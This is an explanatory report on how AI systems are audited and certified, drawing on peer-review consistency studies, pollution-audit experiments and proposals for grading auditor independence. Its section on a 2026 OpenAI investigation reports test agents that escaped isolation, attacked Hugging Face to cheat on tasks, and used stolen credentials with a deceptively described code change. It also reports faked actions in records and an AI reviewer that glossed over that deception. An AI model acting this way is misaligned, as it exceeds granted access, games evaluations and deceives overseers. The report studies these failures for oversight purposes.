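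Each side has a point about a different part of a standard. Countries gain little from inventing their own ways to swap names on applications, and a vendor that has to run three slightly different tests pays three times for much the same information. But countries may reasonably disagree about how much unfairness to tolerate, because that is a political question. They can share the test and set their own limits. If a tool fails 4 of 1,000 independent cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.9%. Based on the same test report, the tool would pass in a country with a limit of 1% and fail in one with a limit of 0.5%.

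Hadfield and Clark would let countries differ on methods too. In their example, seven private regulators check face-recognition systems for equal treatment. Three examine the training data, three test the results statistically and one uses panels of people, like juries. A country that distrusts juries could decline to license the seventh, and a company could choose a regulator that all its markets accept. Each country would keep control, but buyers would have to compare certificates based on quite different evidence. The group at the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society thought buyers could not compare certificates at all unless governments first stated the objectives consistently.

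### Keeping flexibility checkable

A flexible standard can still be checked if vendors must justify departures from a known default. The US Food and Drug Administration takes this approach to food-safety plans. It publishes detailed, non-binding guidance, and a company that prefers another method must show scientifically that its method is equally safe. For the ranking tool, the default might be a recruiter who reads every application. The chain could read a sample of rejections instead if a trial showed that this caught as many wrongly rejected applicants. Coglianese and Lazer note that companies may come to treat such guidance as compulsory, which would reduce flexibility. That would still be better than letting each vendor write its own default.

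The certifier should also publish, with the result, the terms it agreed with the vendor before the test: the profile and tier, any departures from them, and the events that would end the certificate. Otherwise a vendor whose product fails the hospital's limit can claim afterwards that the product was meant for shops.

Finally, the scheme's owner can test the standard's wording. It could give two certifiers the same complete files on 20 tools and have each reach a verdict without knowing the other's. If they disagree on six of the tools, the standard leaves too much to the certifier's judgment, and the owner should tighten the clauses on which they disagreed.

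## What does scientific peer review show about expert judgement?

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, it usually asks other researchers in the field to judge the work, a practice called peer review. Scientists have tested this practice by giving two groups of reviewers the same papers. Reviewers have few written rules to follow. In 2021, reviewers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rated papers from 1 ("trivial or wrong") to 10 ("seminal paper") and largely had to decide for themselves what makes a paper seminal. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites a survey in which 56% of reviewers said they lacked guidance on how to review.

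Peer review is therefore a good place to look for what experts do when a standard leaves nearly everything to their judgement.

### Reviewers and certifiers compared

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe how NeurIPS reviewed papers in 2021. It differs from an ISO/IEC 42001 certification on almost every point:

| | Peer review at NeurIPS | ISO/IEC 42001 certification |
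|---|---|---|
| Who picks the examiner | The conference | The vendor picks the certifier, which picks the auditors |
| Who pays | Nobody, since reviewers are volunteers | The vendor |
| Anonymity | Authors and reviewers don't know each other's names | Both sides know each other |
| Number of examiners | At least three reviewers for nearly every paper, and an area chair who recommends a decision | An audit team, and someone else who makes the decision |
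| Access to evidence | What the authors submit, and their replies to the reviews | Records, staff and sites, sometimes source code and data |
| After an error | The publisher may correct or retract the paper | The certifier may suspend or withdraw the certificate |

Peer reviewers can easily be strict, because they lose no fee when they reject a paper and seldom have to face the authors, but they can also be careless, because hardly anyone will learn who missed an error. A certifier puts its name on the certificate and can see much more of the evidence. If a vendor reports a bias check on 5,000 applications, an auditor can ask for the files, while a reviewer who reads the same claim in a paper usually has to accept it without checking.

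Reviewers and certifiers also decide different things. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its submissions in 2021, so reviewers had to weigh novelty and importance as well as correctness. A certifier doesn't have to ask whether the ranking tool is interesting, and any number of vendors can pass. Certifiers should therefore agree with each other more often than reviewers do, at least where their standard is specific.

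### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. They split the reviewers between the committees at random and accepted any paper that either committee wanted. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that Cortes guessed beforehand that the committees would disagree 25% of the time, and Lawrence guessed 20%.

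The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. This time the committees did not know about it.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee refused | 49% | 51% |

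About half of the accepted papers were accepted because of which committee happened to review them. This is still better than a lottery. If both committees in 2021 had chosen papers at random at the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on 35% of the papers, and each would have rejected 77% of those the other accepted.

The 23% disagreement rate depends on how papers are counted. It falls to 16% if a near miss in one committee and a narrow acceptance in the other count as agreement. It rises to 27% without the 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, which the 23% figure counts as agreements. Some authors also put more effort into answering the committee that seemed friendlier, which may have made the two committees disagree more often.

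When the chairs asked committee members about the split decisions, 48% of the answers attributed them to borderline papers. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. These cases matter more for certification, because a certifier can't excuse missing a fault as a difference of taste.

One committee picked 29 papers for special prominence at the conference and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. If an AI certification scheme adds a "gold" grade, certifiers should therefore expect more disagreement about which systems deserve gold than about which deserve to pass. The committees also flagged 23 and 22 papers for possible ethical problems, again with only three in common. Certifiers face a similar task when they decide whether a hiring tool raises a concern about "harm to society", so they may often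 disagree too.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to the reviewers' scores. After they corrected for reviewers who were generally harsh or generous, about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that the paper's other reviewers did not share. They also counted the papers' citations seven years later. Scores had no relation to citations among accepted papers, but rejected papers with lower scores had fewer citations. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the result is mildly encouraging for certifiers, whose main job is to keep out poor systems.

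### Planted errors

Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. In an example from Cortes and Lawrence, committees that chose papers by the number of references would be perfectly consistent. To test whether reviewers are right, someone has to know the answer in advance, for example by putting errors into a paper before sending it out.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports on 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, who each received three test papers with nine major and five minor errors per paper. On average they found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers between papers made little difference. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and also found no effect from training, although the results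 varied a good deal.

These counts probably make reviewers look worse than they are. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from a similar BMJ test recalled listing three fatal flaws, offering to look for more, then stopping. That is sensible when rejecting a paper, but it is less of an excuse for reviewers who did not recommend rejection, and in the trial they found fewer errors than those who did.

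Several reviewers find more errors than one, but they still miss many. If each finds a major error 29% of the time and they work independently, three reviewers together miss 0.71³, or about 36%, of major errors. The real share is probably higher, because some errors are hard for everyone to find.

Specific questions may work better than general training. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* gave 119 junior researchers, none of whom had reviewed a clinical trial before, an online tool that took them through the items a trial report should contain. They judged an average of 6.39 of nine items correctly, against 5.03 in the journals' usual review. Similarly, *FLAWS* (2025) reports that GPT-4 found more flaws in papers when researchers told it to look for errors than when they asked for a review. These findings give some support to standards that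 tell certifiers what to look for. However, a certifier can use a checklist to confirm that a vendor has described its bias check without establishing that the check is any good.

AI reviewers now find many planted errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems or settings between March and June. The best caught 71 errors, at about 30 cents a paper, and the worst caught 30. All 11 together caught 93. The papers differ from those in the BMJ trial, so the results aren't directly comparable, and newer models would probably do better.

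The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and none of the systems flagged its absence. The fault in the ranking tool's bias check is also an omission. The sample contains no nurses, but it looks fine unless someone notices they are missing.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the most successful systems also made more comments overall. An auditor who has to work through 500 comments to find 71 real faults may save little time. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that the review systems it tested did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones.

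### How to measure agreement

Suppose two certifiers, A and B, each examine the same 100 hiring tools. Each passes 80, and they reach the same verdict on 80.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 70 | 10 |
| **A fails** | 10 | 10 |

An 80% agreement rate between two certifiers can be only 12 percentage points above chance. If each passed 80% of the tools at random, both would pass a tool 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so they would agree 68% of the time.

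Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how far the certifiers get beyond this, as a share of how far they could get. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In practice, the kappa of 0.38 means that a vendor that fails with A has an even chance of passing with B, as the table's bottom row shows.

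Kappa can be low even when certifiers nearly always agree. If certifiers A and B each pass 95 of the 100 tools and agree on 92, kappa is only 0.16. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues that kappa has made peer review look unfairly bad and recommends other measures. The low kappa should still concern the hospital, because B would pass four of the five tools that A fails, but five failures are too few to judge by. A trial of certifiers should therefore include many faulty tools, with faults planted if necessary, and publish all four numbers in the table as well as kappa.

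It also has to be large. With 100 tools, the 95% confidence interval around 0.38 runs from roughly 0.13 to 0.62, but with 20 it would run from below zero to about 0.9. Twenty tools are enough to find badly worded clauses but far too few to measure how well certifiers agree.

### How well do assessors agree?

There is little data of this kind on AI auditors. Davis and colleagues found that over half of the documents in their review did not specify the auditor's role.

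*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of human reviewers at scientific journals, covering 19,443 manuscripts. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls for AI from 0 to 3, using a written rubric and a list of acceptable evidence. In *Arya Forge* (2026), two reviewers running on the same AI model checked 200 records of financial training data.

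| Judges | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Journal reviewers, average of studies | Not given | 0.17 |
| NeurIPS committees, 2014 | 74% | 0.33 |
| NeurIPS committees, 2021 | 77% | 0.34 |
| Two assessors of AI security controls | 60% | 0.58 or 0.73 |
| Two reviewers using one AI model | 80% to 91% | 0.57 to 0.83 |

The tasks and scales differ too much for a ranking. For instance, the kappas for the security controls give partial credit for near misses, and the assessors were within one point on 29 of the 30 controls. *Arya Forge* also warns that "agreement is not accuracy". This applies especially to two copies of one model, which are likely to make the same mistakes.

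The security assessors disagreed mainly where a document described a control but no separate record showed that anyone enforced it. One might credit a written policy of scanning software for vulnerabilities, while the other would want proof that the scan ran. They settled such cases by giving the lower score. Certifiers of AI management systems could adopt the same rule, which would remove much of the room for leniency.

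Experts can disagree even when they have a detailed rulebook. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, helped run a trial with food inspectors around Seattle. For 16 weeks, half of the inspectors spent a day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague and scoring violations separately. They disagreed nearly 60% of the time about identical conditions, although the American model food code is almost 800 pages long. The pairs then discussed their differences, and the department trained them on the rules that caused the most confusion. Inspectors in this group later recorded 17% to 19% more violations, mostly because the lenient ones became stricter, and their scores varied less. Training has been less effective with journal reviewers, perhaps because the inspectors worked on their own disagreements.

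American hospital inspections show how the choice of measure can make a certifier look better. Private accreditors inspect hospitals for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, and state inspectors have re-examined a sample within 60 days. According to Plunkett, in *2020 Report to Congress*, the accreditors kept missing problems with buildings, fire safety and infection control. The regulation, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, illustrates its "rate of disparity" with an invented case. State inspectors visit 200 facilities and find serious deficiencies at 60, and the accreditor had caught 22 of those 60. The rate of disparity is (60 − 22)/200, or 19%, even though the accreditor missed 38 of the 60 facilities with serious deficiencies, or 63%.

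In June 2026 the agency that runs Medicare decided to phase out the repeat inspections. State inspectors will instead accompany the accreditors, according to the American Hospital Association. This saves hospitals a second visit and avoids arguments about what changed between visits, but it measures how accreditors work while someone is watching. An AI vendor can freeze version 4.2 and give identical copies to two examiners, so certifiers of AI don't face quite the same choice.

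### A flood of papers

Peer review needs enough experts with enough time, and AI has made papers much quicker to write. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the past two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. The organisers adopted the rules and still received 1,665, according to STOC's public list. The programme committee has 99 members. If each paper had three readers from the committee, each member would have about 50 papers to read instead of 24, though outside reviewers take some of the load.

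The committee is also worried about authors who use AI to solve an important problem without understanding it. Their proof may be correct, but they can't answer questions about it. STOC's *Call for Papers* sets out the main changes for 2027:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, while the reviews stay confidential.
- Authors must submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes that explains the work.
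- Authors and reviewers may use AI but remain responsible for what they write.

The video has to feature a human author, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. That could penalise a good mathematician who explains things badly. The organisers describe all these rules as experiments.

Other conferences have tried different remedies. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, announced two sets of rules for the conference, one forbidding reviewers to use AI and the other permitting some uses. ICLR limits submissions from authors who supply no reviewer. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, points out that AI can also make reviewing faster and better.

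AI auditors should expect a similar strain. A vendor can now have a language model draft the documents for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit in an afternoon, and because audit time depends mainly on staff numbers, auditors don't get more days to read a longer file. A careful impact assessment is therefore no longer evidence that somebody at the vendor thought about nurses with foreign diplomas.

In an audit, the equivalent of STOC's video is an interview. An auditor can ask the person who signed the impact assessment to explain, without notes, why the bias check includes no nurses. Auditors already interview staff in stage 2, and they should now give these interviews more weight than the documents.

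Certifiers charge for every audit, so more work brings in money to hire people, whereas a conference has to find more volunteers. But certifiers will find it harder than conferences to use AI. STOC made submissions public partly so that reviewers could give them to a language model without breaking confidentiality. An auditor has to keep a vendor's source code and complaint files confidential, and so can give them only to a model that runs somewhere the vendor trusts.

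### What certifiers can borrow

Peer review's use of several reviewers is worth copying, within limits. A second full audit of the ranking tool's vendor would take about 12 more days. NeurIPS duplicated the review of a tenth of its papers for about 10% more work, and a certification scheme could similarly audit a random tenth of its clients twice. The two teams would need to finish their reports before comparing them, or the second opinion would be worth little.

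Adding AI reviewers is cheaper, but they may provide fewer independent opinions than there are reviewers. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites research in which nine AI judges from seven model families amounted to roughly two independent votes. Litvak ran the same models three times and found no additional errors, while combining different systems raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93. These results are compatible because a second model can spot errors the first missed even if the two usually agree. A certifier should therefore use different models to search for faults but be wary of counting their votes, especially if one of them is the model inside the tool.

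Publishing reports would also suit certification, provided that refusals are included. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers but keeps those of rejected papers private unless the authors agree. In certification, the refusals matter more. If certifier B could read why certifier A had failed a tool, the vendor would have less than an even chance of passing at the second attempt. A scheme might give vendors a few months before publishing a refusal, since they will object that publication could ruin a small company over a fault it can fix in a week.

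Science also depends on anyone being able to challenge a paper after it is published. *To Err Is Human* (2025), for example, used AI to look for objective mistakes in papers already published by leading AI conferences and a journal. Nobody can check a certificate this way if its evidence is confidential. The certifier could at least publish its method and its retired test cases, so the hospital could repeat the name swap on its own applications. If the hospital got a much worse result, the certifier should have to reopen the case.

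Anonymous volunteer reviewers are a poor model for certifiers, because someone has to be accountable for a certificate. Certifiers also have to judge an AI system more than once because, unlike a published paper, it keeps changing.

Arbitrary rejections are also tolerable in peer review because authors can submit their papers elsewhere. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other good venues, which is a healthy correction when two committees disagree on about a quarter of the papers. A vendor whose tool marks down nurses' foreign diplomas could likewise apply to another certifier after a refusal. It would need only one lenient certifier, and the nurses would never learn how many others had refused.

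## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

If a vendor can take its ranking tool to another certifier after a refusal, every certifier knows that it may lose a client by being strict. This can affect the result even if the vendor never threatens or bribes anyone.

### Threats to an auditor's independence

Fees are the best-known threat, but there are others. At the vendor of the ranking tool, they might look like this:

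- The vendor pays the certifier's fees and can hire a competitor next year.
- The certifier also sells the vendor advice on information security, which is worth more than the audit.
- The auditor helped to design the bias check that she now has to judge.
- The same auditor has visited for six years and has come to trust the engineers.
- The auditor hopes to get a better-paid job at the vendor.
- The vendor decides which records the auditor sees and which findings its customers can read.

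ISO's rules for bodies that certify AI management systems forbid them from consulting for their clients or doing their clients' internal audits. This bars a certifier from selling security advice to a client or judging its own work. The rules do allow the client to pay the certifier, and New York's Local Law 144 likewise allows companies to pay their auditors.

Control over publication is easy to overlook because the audit itself may be sound. Raji and colleagues argue that a company that manages publication can manipulate the work of the consultants it hires. They give the example of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants and hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its product. They also mention Clearview AI, a face-recognition company that used a civil-liberties group's test method to advertise itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups". The claim did not address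 the legal complaints about how the company had obtained the faces.

### When honesty pays

Suppose a certifier earns $120,000 a year from the vendor. If it is lenient it will keep the contract for five more years, and if it is strict it will lose the contract now. Leniency is then worth *V* = $600,000. But someone may discover that the certificate is false, with probability *p*, and the certifier would then lose an amount *L*, made up of other clients, its accreditation and perhaps damages in court. Honesty pays when the expected loss is greater than the gain:

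*pL* > *V*, or *L* > *V*/*p*

| Chance of discovery | Loss needed to make honesty pay |
|---|---|
| 2% | $30 million |
| 5% | $12 million |
| 20% | $3 million |
| 50% | $1.2 million |

A certifier worth only $4 million can't lose $30 million. At a 2% chance of discovery, its expected loss is at most $80,000, however severe the official penalty. The chance of discovery would have to be more than 15% to make this certifier honest.

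In practice *V* may be smaller than the fees from one client, because a strict certifier may keep the client anyway. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant two years running and kept it as a client, but lost the platform X. If a strict certifier has only an even chance of losing the vendor, leniency gains it $300,000 and every loss in the table halves. But *V* may also be larger, because a reputation for leniency may attract new clients and a certifier that skips the tests saves the cost of doing them.

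Rechecking one certificate in five gives less than a 20% chance of discovery if the second examiner misses some false certificates. If the examiner recognises three out of four, *p* is 15% and the necessary loss rises to $4 million.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Economists have tested these incentives on auditors who measure pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants have needed a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send the results to the state regulator.

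As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. So many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

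The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half of them, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, without warning and usually within two weeks.
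- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants went on choosing their own auditors. Towards the end, the colleges also checked a sample of these plants without telling the auditors in advance, which let the researchers compare honesty under the two systems. The researchers' estimates imply roughly these figures:

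| | Plant chose and paid | Random assignment, central pay and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the legal limit, according to the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |

Auditors chosen by the plants reported about a third of the violations, while assigned auditors reported about six in seven, so false reports fell by about 80%. The false readings clustered just below the limit. At plants that chose their own auditor, 73% of the auditors' readings for soot and dust from boilers were just below it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

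In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more honestly where they were assigned, so better auditors don't explain the difference. This is encouraging, because some psychologists have argued that auditors who become involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial however hard they try.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors than at the others. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest audits probably changed what plants did mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them. When the regulator found a plant at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure notices or orders to cut off the electricity,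 compared with fewer than 10% when a plant was just above the limit.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Pay for accuracy may have helped, since reported pollution at the treated plants jumped when it began. The changes also support each other. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have stayed valuable despite the checks. If nobody had checked, auditors could have kept the higher fee and still sold false readings.

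The reform did not solve the problem of missing audits, which New York also has. About three in ten plants filed no report, whether or not they were assigned an auditor. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the checkers might in time begin to collude with the auditors. They put the cost at around $1,300 per plant, including some of the pollution-control equipment, and tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300.

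### Factory inspections and privacy seals

There is similar evidence from elsewhere, which matters because pollution audits in one Indian state might be unusually corrupt. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit and when a member of the audit team had inspected the factory before, while better-trained teams reported more violations.

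The study did not assign auditors at random, so factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways. Still, the result matches the Gujarat finding on payment and adds evidence on familiarity. It also suggests a cheap way to improve the ranking tool's audit. If a group of hospitals, rather than the vendor, paid for the audit, the auditor's next contract would depend on customers who want to know about faults. ISO would call this a second-party assessment, but it might well be stricter than many third-party ones.

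Certification can go wrong even without pressure on the certifier, because untrustworthy businesses may be more likely to seek it. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) compared websites with and without a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, and found that the certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. A dubious site gains more from a seal than a well-known shop that customers already trust. If the issuer checks very little, the seal costs both about the same, so the dubious site has more reason to buy it.

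Randomly assigning auditors would not have fixed this by itself, because the examination also has to be hard for a dubious applicant to pass.

### A free investigation at OpenAI

An auditor can also depend on a company that pays it nothing. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how to cheat on the tasks. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

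METR took no fee for this. METR relies on donations and refuses money from AI companies and from employees of the leading ones. But it accepted computing credits from OpenAI, and used about $400,000 worth to analyse some 1,300 very long records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had other kinds of influence as well:

- It chose the dates that the investigation covered, which ended on 13 July, although its agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after that.
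- It agreed with the investigators on seven questions, and these left out whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.
- It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it commented on the draft's emphasis and tone.

The investigation used up the $400,000, so METR made no profit from it. METR risked losing access to the next investigation if it was harsh, so that access is its *V*. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after an incident affected its judgement in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version on the online forum LessWrong, called METR's future access and free credits "entirely dependent on OpenAI's goodwill", but praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI's terms.

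To its credit, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and increased the number of records from about 285 to 1,300. The report is also unflattering to the company. METR has a strong reason to be honest, since it depends almost entirely on its reputation with donors and the public. However, nobody outside OpenAI can check METR's reading of the records, so a lenient judgement would probably go undiscovered.

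The credits created a different problem, which would have remained even if METR had paid for them. The investigators used them to run GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. They had to rely on much of Sol's analysis without checking it. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's software and had given the change an innocent-looking description. Sol's account did not make the deception clear. METR saw no sign that Sol was lying, but was not confident that its investigators would have noticed if it were.

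METR could have afforded the credits, which came to less than 1% of the $71 million in commitments it raised that year. A model from another company would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor process its secrets. The best option may have been an open model that the investigators controlled, running on OpenAI's computers.

### What the remedies cost

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy. Without it, outsiders wouldn't know about the $400,000. But it leaves the conflict of interest in place, and readers tend to use it poorly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't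 correct for it enough. A hospital that reads "the vendor paid for this audit" likewise can't tell how much to discount the findings.

Rotation brings in an auditor who is not yet friends with the engineers, and the factory audits suggest that this helps. But Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with the same plant, and over a quarter of the readings were still false. A plant that has to change auditors can look for another lenient one. Rotation is also expensive for complex clients, since each new auditor has to learn the system from the beginning. Three former heads of the American financial regulator supported compulsory rotation of company auditors in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

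A cooling-off period restricts the jobs auditors can take later. American law, for example, bars an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year if someone from the audit team leaves to become the company's chief executive or finance chief. In frontier AI, a few companies employ most of the experts. If auditors could not work for any of those companies for two years afterwards, many good candidates would never become auditors. A ban that covered only the companies an auditor had examined would deter fewer of them.

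With pooled funding, an auditor does not depend on any single client for income. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends a fund run by an independent non-profit, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to meet entry requirements, such as good security of their own and experience of attacking AI systems to find weaknesses. Public money is another source. *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), from the American government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, reported fears that clients would capture the auditors they hire, and favoured more federal support for independent auditing. Pooled funding does little good, though, if the company still chooses the auditor or can stop contributing after a bad report.

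Random assignment stops developers from choosing their own certifier. It would be practical for hiring tools, because many certifiers can learn to run the same tests. Suppose certification costs $20,000 and repeating the main tests costs $3,000. Rechecking one tool in five would add an average of $600 per tool, or 3%. Rechecking should also be easier than in Gujarat, where pollution could change between two visits, because a second examiner can test the same version of the software. For frontier developers, the certifier would be drawn from only a handful of organisations. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need a long time to get to know a client, so a three-year term might be better than a new draw every year.

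The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines several of these ideas. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. The government would oversee the auditing firms directly. The paper compares this system to the auditing of American companies' accounts, which outside firms carry out under the supervision of an independent board, although those companies still choose their auditors.

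| Remedy | Main threat it reduces | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hidden conflicts | Almost none | Can make biased advice worse |
| Rotation | Familiarity | New auditors must learn the system | Helpful in factory audits, not enough in Gujarat |
| Cooling-off period | Future jobs | Fewer people willing to audit | Little that bears on AI |
| Pooled funding | Fees | Someone has to run the fund | Tested only together with assignment and checks |
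| Random assignment with rechecks | Fees and choice of a lenient auditor | Around $1,300 per plant in Gujarat | A randomised experiment |
| Clearinghouse | Fees and choice of a lenient auditor | A new federal institution | None yet, but its design resembles Gujarat's |

The clearinghouse's weak point is that companies would opt in to the fees. A developer that expected a bad result could stay out, and the clearinghouse would have a reason to please the developers that fund it. A law that requires audits, like the one in Illinois, could remove both problems by making every covered developer use the clearinghouse. Even then, the design should include rechecks, because there is no evidence from Gujarat that neutral assignment works without them.

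California's legislature has passed a bill requiring a state agency to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

### Grading independence

Most rules treat an auditor as either independent or not. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, a proposal from September 2026, instead grades each audit from 0 to 3 on three questions: which party controls the auditor, what technology the auditor's AI shares with the system under audit (the "substrate"), and who could have tampered with the evidence.

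| Grade | Party | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operators review their own system | The same model, tools and hosting | The system's own account of what it did |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version, with some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the client pays | A different model family, supplier and tools | Signed records that an outside witness can show to be unaltered |
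| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI components, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records from protected hardware that prevents the provider from inventing them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, on the reasoning that someone who wants an undeserved pass will attack the weakest point. A regulator's own auditor would get 0 if it relied entirely on the client's model and the client's unverified account.

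It matters what a reviewer is built on, because systems built on the same model tend to miss the same faults. Suppose the ranking tool and each AI reviewer miss 10% of faults, and nearly half of those misses, 4.6% of all faults, come from a blind spot they share. However many such reviewers the certifier adds, that 4.6% still goes undetected. Adding a single reviewer whose mistakes were unrelated to the tool's would leave 10% of 10%, or 1%, undetected. The proposal derives the 4.6% from a study of AI judges and treats it as an upper bound, so the advantage of an unrelated reviewer may be smaller.

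The proposal also estimates what share of the faults a system missed would reach the final report. It multiplies the chance that the auditor catches a fault by the chance that it reports what it caught. An outside firm that uses the client's own model catches about 10% of the faults and reports 90% of those, so about 9% reach the report. With another supplier's model and fixed checks, the firm catches 86%, and the share that reaches the report rises to 77%. By these figures, the choice of model seems to matter far more than who pays.

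However, these figures are assumptions, and the 90% looks high for an auditor that the client pays. In Gujarat, such auditors reported only about 35% of violations. If the firm with the better technology were no more honest than that, its result would fall from 77% to 30%. Assigned auditors in Gujarat reported 86% of violations, and that rate would raise the firm's result to 74%. AI auditors may be more honest than Gujarat's were, but with figures from real auditors, the proposal's formula makes who chooses and pays the auditor about as important as technology.

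On a plain reading of the table, METR's investigation at OpenAI gets 2 for party, because METR is a separate organisation but had no enforceable right of access. It gets 0 or 1 for substrate and 1 for evidence, since OpenAI supplied the records. At least 96 of those records also contained actions the agents had faked. The overall grade is therefore 0 or 1, below the 2 the proposal suggests for high-risk systems.

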